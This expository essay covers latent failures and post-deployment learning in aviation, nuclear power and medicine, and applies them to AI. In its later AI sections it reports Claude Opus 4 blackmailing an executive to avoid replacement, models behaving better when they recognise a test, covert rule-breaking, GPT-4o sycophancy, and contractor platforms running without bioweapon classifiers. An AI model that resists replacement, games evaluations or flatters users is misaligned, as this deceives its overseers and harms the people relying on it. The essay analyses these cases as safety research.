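# Latent failures that surface only after deployment, and how safety-critical industries learn from them

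## What a latent failure is

A latent failure is a fault or weakness in a system that has not yet caused visible harm. The system can be an aircraft type, a reactor, a drug, a hospital ward's routines or a piece of software, and it can be in use for years before anyone discovers the fault. The idea developed in research on the industrial disasters of the 1980s, when investigators kept finding causes that had been in place long before the accident. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have routines for finding such faults in equipment and procedures already in use. AI developers also release products before anyone knows all their faults, but they have had much less practice at finding those faults after release.

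### Active and latent failures

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished two ways in which people contribute to accidents, and most later work builds on this distinction. Active failures are errors and rule violations by the people operating the system, such as pilots, control-room staff and train drivers, and they cause damage almost immediately. Latent failures, in his original sense, are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger such as an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. The people responsible for latent failures usually work far from the controls, as designers, senior managers, regulators or maintenance staff.

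One of Reason's cases is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Sailing with the doors open was the active failure. He traced this to an overworked and undermanned crew and strong management pressure to keep to a tight docking schedule at Dover. The ship was also nose-down that day because an unusually high tide had coincided with unsuitable docking facilities. He argued that in accidents of this kind, each cause is necessary but none is sufficient.

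Reason took his numbers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%. Reason put the share that operators had initiated at only about 8%, and traced most to maintenance or to decisions by managers. The figures are consistent with his argument but are weak evidence for it, because analysts sorted the causes after the events and the count leaves out plants that had the same deficiencies and no event.

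Reason drew an organisation as five planes, one behind another: decision makers, line management, the preconditions for work (reliable equipment, trained staff), the work itself, and the defences. An accident happens only when an unsafe act gets through all the defences, and in a well-protected system very few do. A later version of the drawing is much better known. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it, each barrier between a hazard and its victim is a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random, and harm follows when the holes happen to line up.

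How often a hazard gets through several barriers depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, a hazard gets through all three once in a million attempts. If a single cause makes two of them fail together, it gets through once in ten thousand. An inspector who checked each barrier separately would not notice the difference, because each would still fail one time in a hundred.

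In later work, including his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason used the term "latent conditions" instead of latent failures. The newer term no longer implies that somebody blundered. A manager who sets staffing levels on a limited budget may make a sensible decision and still leave a gap somewhere. Reason had made a similar point in 1990, when he argued that even in the best-run organisations a significant number of influential decisions later prove mistaken, so the practical task is to detect their effects and recover from them.

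### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computer systems use more precise terms, which the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie did much to standardise. A fault is the defect itself, and it is dormant until something activates it. An error is the incorrect internal state that an activated fault produces. A failure is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

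A pension program written in the 1970s might store years as two digits. This fault is present from the day the programmer writes the code, but it has no effect for a quarter of a century. In January 2000, the program calculates the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00, and the result, −35, is an error in its memory. If another part of the program rejects negative ages and passes the case to a clerk, the error spreads no further. If the payment does not go out, the system has failed. That failure can start the same sequence in a larger system, because a component's failure is a fault in any system that depends on it.

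In these terms, a latent failure is usually a fault rather than a failure. It may be dormant because the conditions that would activate it have not come up, or it may be active and producing errors every day that nobody recognises. More testing under unusual conditions helps find a dormant fault. The conditions for an active fault are already present, so finding it depends on someone looking at the right output.

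### Near misses, accepted risks and changed surroundings

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either through luck or because a defence held. A latent failure is a state of the system, and it can exist for years without producing any event. If a ferry sails with its doors open on a calm day and returns safely, the voyage is a near miss, and the schedule and staffing that led to it are the latent failures. Engineers call an observed event a precursor when it forms part of a known path to an accident. Many near misses are precursors, but a near miss can also belong to no path that anyone has mapped.

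Some hazards in a released system are not latent, because they are known and have been accepted. A regulator may approve a drug with a listed side effect, for example, after weighing the risk against the benefit. That acceptance covers only the use the regulator had in mind. In a different group of patients, the same property of the drug may pose a risk that nobody has accepted or even considered.

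A sound design can also become unsafe when its surroundings change. The two-digit year is a borderline case. It was a reasonable way to save expensive memory in a program that its owners meant to scrap in 1985, but it became a fault when they kept the program running. An engineer who checks such a design against its original specification will find nothing wrong, so somebody has to keep checking whether the specification still matches the conditions in which people use the design.

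### The contractor chats without filters

An AI case from 2026 illustrates these categories. Anthropic runs its Claude models with classifiers, which are filter programs meant to block help with building biological weapons. On 14 August 2026, the company published a Risk Report disclosing a gap in this filtering. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and test the models, lacked the classifiers until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day.

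The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so traffic that the classifiers would have flagged never reached a reviewer. The company had chosen to run internal traffic without filters, but the same setting was a latent failure when applied to contractor traffic.

It also shows why holes do not always open independently. Anthropic's plan for these safeguards has several layers: real-time classifiers first, then offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. On the contractor platforms, one flag removed both the classifiers and the record that reviewers would have needed. Access control was also weak there, because outside vendors vetted the contractors and many of those vendors lacked screening that would have stopped someone who wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic conceded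 in a footnote that such a person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review is decent evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, because staff read almost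 nothing that the model hadn't flagged.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The report rated the risk as very low, and the company later said it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has now raised the rating to low because the assessors learnt that a defence they were counting on was missing, not because anyone had found new harm. The revision concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, and is separate from a similar change to the company's rating for misaligned model behaviour.

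A second incident on the same platforms was a near miss. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Since the contractors were already willing to break the rules, the remaining trigger would have been a wish to build a weapon.

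### Five dates in the life of a fault

Arguments about whether an organisation "should have known" often confuse moments that are months or years apart. It helps to separate five of them.

| Date | What happens | The contractor filters |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The fault enters the system | May 2025, when models with the safeguards went into use |
| Triggering | Conditions arise in which the fault has an effect | With the first exchange that the classifiers should have screened |
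| Detection | The responsible organisation learns that something is wrong | Probably by April 2026, when the gap closed |
| Correct explanation | Someone establishes the actual cause | By August 2026, when Anthropic described the flag |
| Correction | A change removes or reduces the fault | April 2026 for the filters, August 2026 for the February rating |

The detection lag is the time between a failure occurring and the responsible organisation learning of it. For the contractor filters it was probably close to eleven months. Exposure is the amount of use over which a fault could have appeared, measured in flights, operating hours, patients or, for an AI model, queries. A longer lag does not always mean more exposure. A fault in a rarely flown aircraft may go undetected for ten years with very little exposure, while 133 million exchanges took place in less than one year. In medicine, manufacturers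 and regulators try to shorten the lag through post-market surveillance, the systematic search for harms from a drug or device after it is approved for sale.

A corrective action is a change to a released system, or to how people use it, that removes or reduces a known fault. Aviation regulators can compel one with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict an aircraft type already in service. Organisations sometimes act before they can explain a fault, as when an airline grounds a fleet because it does not yet know what is wrong. They can also act on a mistaken explanation and leave the fault in place.

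Several habits of judgement make people slower to detect and explain latent failures, even when the signs are there. People judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time (outcome bias), so a risky choice that ended well looks like a good one. Groups gradually accept a departure from a standard because no harm has followed, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance. An event's salience, meaning how strongly it draws attention because it is severe, well publicised or close to the observer, is only loosely related to how much people could learn from it.

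A failure "surfaces only after deployment" if the fault is introduced on or before the day of release and detected after it. The fault may be triggered before or after release. Some faults are first triggered in service because no test reproduced the right conditions. Others had already produced errors during testing, but the testers missed them or mistook them for something else. Maintenance crews and software updates also introduce faults into systems released long before. For a product that changes every few weeks, it makes sense to treat each change as a separate release with its own dates.

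Some people may detect a failure while others remain unaware of it. A contractor who asked the model a dangerous question could have seen it answer when a member of the public would have been blocked. Anthropic's reviewers could not have seen this, because the flag had stopped the logging. In other cases a mechanic knows about a fault for years and the manufacturer does not, or the manufacturer knows and the regulator does not. Reason described how senior managers can protect themselves from bad news, for instance by blaming a poor safety record on careless operators. The detection that counts is by an organisation with the power to correct the fault, which may learn of it long after someone else does.

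### Are there always latent failures?

The physician Richard Cook (1998) went further than Reason in *How Complex Systems Fail*, claiming that complex systems such as hospitals, transport networks and power grids cannot run without multiple flaws. Because no single flaw is enough to cause an accident, the people who work there treat each one as minor. The set of flaws keeps changing as technology and work organisation change, and because attempts to remove old flaws introduce new ones. The system is always partly broken, but it keeps working because it has spare capacity and skilled people work around the defects.

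If Cook is right, it is a mistake to search for the "root cause" of an accident, because several causes had to combine to produce it. A remedy aimed at the last accident also does little good, since that exact combination was unlikely to recur and the added rule or device makes the system more complicated. His account is easy to believe for a hospital, but he argued from general considerations and gave no counts, so he left open how many flaws a given system contains and how dangerous they are.

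If every system has latent failures all the time, finding some after an accident does not explain the accident, because an equally thorough search of a system that had no accident would also have found some. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* counts as latent failures all managerial aspects that may contain critical issues, from poor decisions to flawed design, and an investigator using a definition that wide will always find one. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once its outcome is known, makes this problem worse.

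Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", disease agents that a body carries without being ill. He wrote that the comparison would be worthless if people could identify the pathogens only in retrospect, for one particular accident. He argued that although nobody can foresee all the local triggers, someone with enough access to the system and knowledge of it can look for latent failures before an accident. They can then check whether organisations with more latent failures go on to have more accidents.

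A condition therefore counts as a latent failure if someone could have stated it and checked it against a requirement before any harm occurred. The contractor filters qualify because an engineer could have asked in June 2025 whether the classifiers ran on every route by which outsiders reach the model, and answered the question the same week. A claim that the company had a poor safety culture, made for the first time in an accident report, does not qualify unless its author can say what an observer should have measured the year before.

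Reason also distinguished between types and tokens. A single misapplied flag is a token, and its type is any setting that disables both a safeguard and the record that it was disabled. Searching for the type may turn up faults unrelated to biology or contractors. Anthropic drew roughly this inference when it wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought this was the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and the scale at which they occur.

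The reply does not fully answer Cook. He granted that people can find flaws in advance, but thought they have difficulty seeing which ones might contribute to an accident. An inspector with a list of four hundred defects and money to repair forty has that problem. Reason's proposal needs evidence that some measurable conditions predict accidents better than others. He could cite one comparison, by Kjellén in 1983, of safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. Top management's concern with safety separated the two groups best, and an effective safety information system came second. This is the right kind of evidence, but there was very little of it in 1990, and Reason himself called the pathogen idea "far from being a workable theory".

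## Why testing before release misses rare failures

Suppose a company tests a new product 10,000 times and nothing goes wrong. The product may still have a fault so rare that 10,000 tests were unlikely to trigger it. The company can use simple statistics to calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If the product is heavily used, a failure too rare to show up in testing can happen many times a day.

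### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a failure in any single test, and assume that p is the same every time and that one test doesn't affect another. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, a result known as the "rule of three". For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

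A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of going undetected in 10,000 tests. If customers then use the product 10 million times a day, the fault causes about 100 failures a day. The testers would have needed 300,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of no more than one failure a day, they would have needed 30 million, which is as many times as customers use the product in three days.

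*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only a rate above about 5%. Drug-safety staff also use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can apply it to subgroups. The bound is much weaker for a small subgroup. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if only 150 of them were over 80, the bound for that age group is 1 in 50.

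The bound is not an estimate of the actual rate, and it leaves out what people already knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge in the calculation, because a deliberately pessimistic bound can lead to bad decisions later. This works well for a new version of a familiar drug, but there may be little earlier knowledge to include for a new kind of product.

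### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this is a reasonable requirement. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

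By the rule of three, showing this rate through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to reach that total. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They asked how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours.

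| Copies on test at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has even odds of surviving another 1,000, and even odds of surviving another billion require a billion failure-free hours first. Any greater confidence after a short test has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. In one of their examples, an observer who needs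 even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester would almost never see such an error, but if 5,000 customers run the program all year, each of these faults causes about one error a year between them.

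Butler and Finelli extended this kind of trend to the failure rate that aviation requires. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had brought the failure rate below one in a thousand inputs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that every repair works and adds no new fault, which engineers can confirm only by running the repaired program for a long time.

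Cheaper computing has since made some of this testing possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, but that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also rejected the hard numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the claims that testing can support depend on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

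### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model costs far less to test than an airliner, but people also use it far more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another.

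Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share of requests rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

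These figures depend on an automatic judge, and at this scale even a small error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to have produced something harmful. The differences between models suggest the result isn't all judge error, but this is the kind of doubt Littlewood and Strigini had in mind.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare behaviour from fewer samples. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even for a query that has never produced a bad answer. They then look at how fast the probability rises among the most dangerous queries. With 1,000 test queries, they can compare the top 1% with the top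 0.1% and extend the trend to the top 0.001%, or one query in 100,000.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The researchers convert each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

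Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of worst-query risk, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer feel safe. The forecasts never covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries because checking anything larger would have cost too much. A developer going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be forecasting across a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any the researchers checked.

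Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, draw answers from this altered version, and weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance in the altered model and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

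Newer work tries to estimate lower probabilities or to avoid building an altered model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical, and proposes a way to score estimates that accounts for the consequences of both overestimating and underestimating. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

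These methods make the rule of three less of an obstacle because each test yields more information than a pass or fail. They still require someone to define the bad behaviour in advance, and test queries that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when test queries differ from real ones. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

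### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew much higher than the propeller airliners of its day, so its cabin had to hold a greater difference in pressure, and the fuselage expanded and relaxed on every flight. Repeated loading can cause metal fatigue, in which cracks form and slowly lengthen even at stresses well below those that would break the metal at once.

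While developing the Comet, De Havilland pressurised a section of the forward fuselage to twice the normal working pressure. Its engineers expected a cabin with that much reserve strength to resist fatigue as well. In 1953, with the Comet already in service, the company checked this by repeatedly pressurising the same section. It withstood more than 16,000 cycles, which looked like a comfortable margin, before the skin failed at the corner of a window.

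The earlier overload had made that section unusually resistant to fatigue. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, stretched permanently. The metal around it stretched only elastically, so it sprang back when the pressure came off and squeezed the corners. On each later cycle, the pressure had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull a crack open. The Comets that carried passengers had gone through a much milder pressure test, so they had less of this protection.

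On 10 January 1954, a BOAC Comet broke up near Elba shortly after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights. BOAC suspended its Comet services while investigators looked for a cause, but much of the wreckage was still on the seabed. The investigators thought fire was the most likely explanation, and de Havilland made dozens of modifications to address fire and other possible causes. BOAC resumed Comet passenger flights on 23 March, although nobody had established why the aircraft had crashed.

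Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a second Comet broke up near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing all 21 people on board. This aircraft had made only about 900 pressurised flights. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

At Farnborough, engineers from the Royal Aircraft Establishment built a tank around the fuselage of another Comet, with the wings sticking out, and filled the tank and the cabin with water. They raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights while jacks loaded the wings. Water hardly compresses, so it releases little energy when a cabin splits. With air, the fuselage would have exploded and destroyed much of the evidence.

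The aircraft in the tank had made about 1,230 pressurised flights in service. In June 1954, after about 1,830 more in the tank, its cabin split at the corner of a window. That summer, salvage crews also recovered part of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, which had signs of fatigue at the corner of an opening for a radio aerial. Lord Cohen's court of inquiry concluded in its 1955 report that fatigue had caused the Elba accident and seemed to explain the Naples accident too.

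The 1953 test therefore overstated the cabin's life more than fivefold compared with the aircraft tested in the tank, and more than twelvefold compared with the one lost near Elba. Testing a second section that had not been overloaded would probably have revealed the mistake, but running the original test for longer would not. Manufacturers now generally use separate structures for strength and fatigue tests.

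### Models that recognise a test

Unlike aluminium parts, language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They can therefore behave differently in testing and in use. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

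Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

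This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the model sorted the runs itself and the two groups may have differed in other ways. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provided better evidence later that year by editing models' written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became less common when they added the idea that the model was being tested, and more common when they removed it.

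The rule of three can't correct for a model that behaves differently in tests, because the bound applies only to situations that the model treats like those in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 real tasks but almost never in tasks that look like tests. A developer could run 30,000 tests without a failure and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when the rate in real tasks is ten times that.

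Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make this point more broadly in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, arguing that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to settings with different tools, incentives or monitoring. Their article has no new measurements, and they accept that controlled simulations do not establish how often deployed models misbehave. Their argument is still a good reason to test models on realistic tasks, ideally taken from actual use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or a small beta release, although users may change what they ask once a more capable model is available.

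### The trait that OpenAI did not measure

A failure can also be common in both testing and use and still go undetected because nobody measures it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

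OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree too readily.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, whose results looked good, and safety checks aimed mainly at serious harms. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the evaluation and A/B test results were positive.

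Running the same tests a hundred times as often would not have helped, and might have increased OpenAI's confidence, because flattery probably improved the user ratings that the company was relying on. In the previous section's terms, the fault was active rather than dormant. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch. That should help it catch a return of sycophancy, but it may have no test for the next unwanted trait either.

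### What other evidence can add

One reply is that other evidence can make up for the limits of testing, which engineers have never relied on alone. They can also analyse a design to find out how it might fail, include backups, and release the product in stages. Commercial aviation does all of this and has an excellent safety record, even though nobody tests an airliner for three billion hours.

Design analysis can reveal dangers that would almost never come up in a test. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, describes an airliner with four generator control units installed close together below a galley. Water from an overflowing sink ruined all four at once. An engineer could have found that danger on a drawing. Mathematical proofs can go further and show that a program meets its specification in every case, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed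 out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

A good development record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an observer starts with no opinion about a method and then sees it produce n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

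Redundancy can greatly reduce the failure rate but, as with the three barriers in the previous section, only if the backups fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written versions of a program that vote on each answer, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't. Engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, and these may be too rare to appear in any practical test.

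The evidence is against assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately, ran each on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately may still get the same cases wrong. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diversity can be expected to deliver some increase in reliability over a single version, but this does not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates together.

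Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but not strong enough for the strictest requirements. They recommended designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time took this approach. Under it, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection.

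Releasing a product in stages limits the harm from faults that testing misses. If a company first gives the product to 1% of its customers, who use it 100,000 times a day in total, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. By then it will have caused about three failures, instead of about 300 if every customer had the product. McCormick and colleagues recommend introducing new kinds of aircraft gradually for similar reasons. For example, a crop-spraying aircraft with no pilot can fly over a field that its operator keeps clear of people.

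A staged release works only if the fault appears early and someone recognises it. The Comet flew for about twenty months before the Elba accident, so a few weeks of limited service would have revealed nothing about fatigue. OpenAI's A/B test was also a staged release, and its users were already talking to the sycophantic model. The company missed the fault because it asked whether users liked the model, and they did.

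## Why near misses are read as proof of safety

A fault that gets through testing often gives warnings in service before it does serious harm. Mechanics find a scorched seal after a flight that landed on time, or an alarm sounds and stops before anyone finds the cause. Such near misses should be the least harmful way to discover a latent failure, but people often feel safer after one because nothing bad happened.

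### Outcome bias

Part of the explanation is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

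Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they ended well than when they ended badly. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but it had influenced their ratings too. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again. The original design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions of a case and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

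In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also took account of what he had missed, rating the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. They could do this because the researchers told them how the gamble would have turned out, whereas after a real near miss somebody has to work out what might have happened.

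Outcomes carry some information. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that the decision maker knew of a danger and ignored it, and that the results of many similar decisions help people estimate the odds of the next one. A safe flight is therefore some evidence of safety, but people tend to give it too much weight. They also remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. This makes latent failures harder to find, because almost all the decisions in their early history turned out well.

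### The near-miss experiments

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped investigating a possible design flaw because time was short. Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. A third group read that the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but ratings after the failure differed significantly.

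The manager had made the same decisions in every case, so an unbiased judge would have given the same rating each time. The near miss and the failure had also revealed the same flaw and differed only in the position of the sun. Participants still rated the near miss like the success, which had revealed no flaw.

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had estimates of how likely its wheels were to fail. One group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses, as the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper shows. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt the risk was lower, though they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. An engineer can therefore quote the correct failure rate and still feel comfortable ignoring it. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following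 near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the case in front of them and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur and seeing it as one that almost happened. For example, a family whose house has come through three hurricanes undamaged might consider it resilient, but remembering that the last storm dropped a tree on the car next door could make it seem vulnerable. They used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who thought of a disaster that did not occur made riskier decisions, and thinking of one that almost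 happened counteracted this effect.

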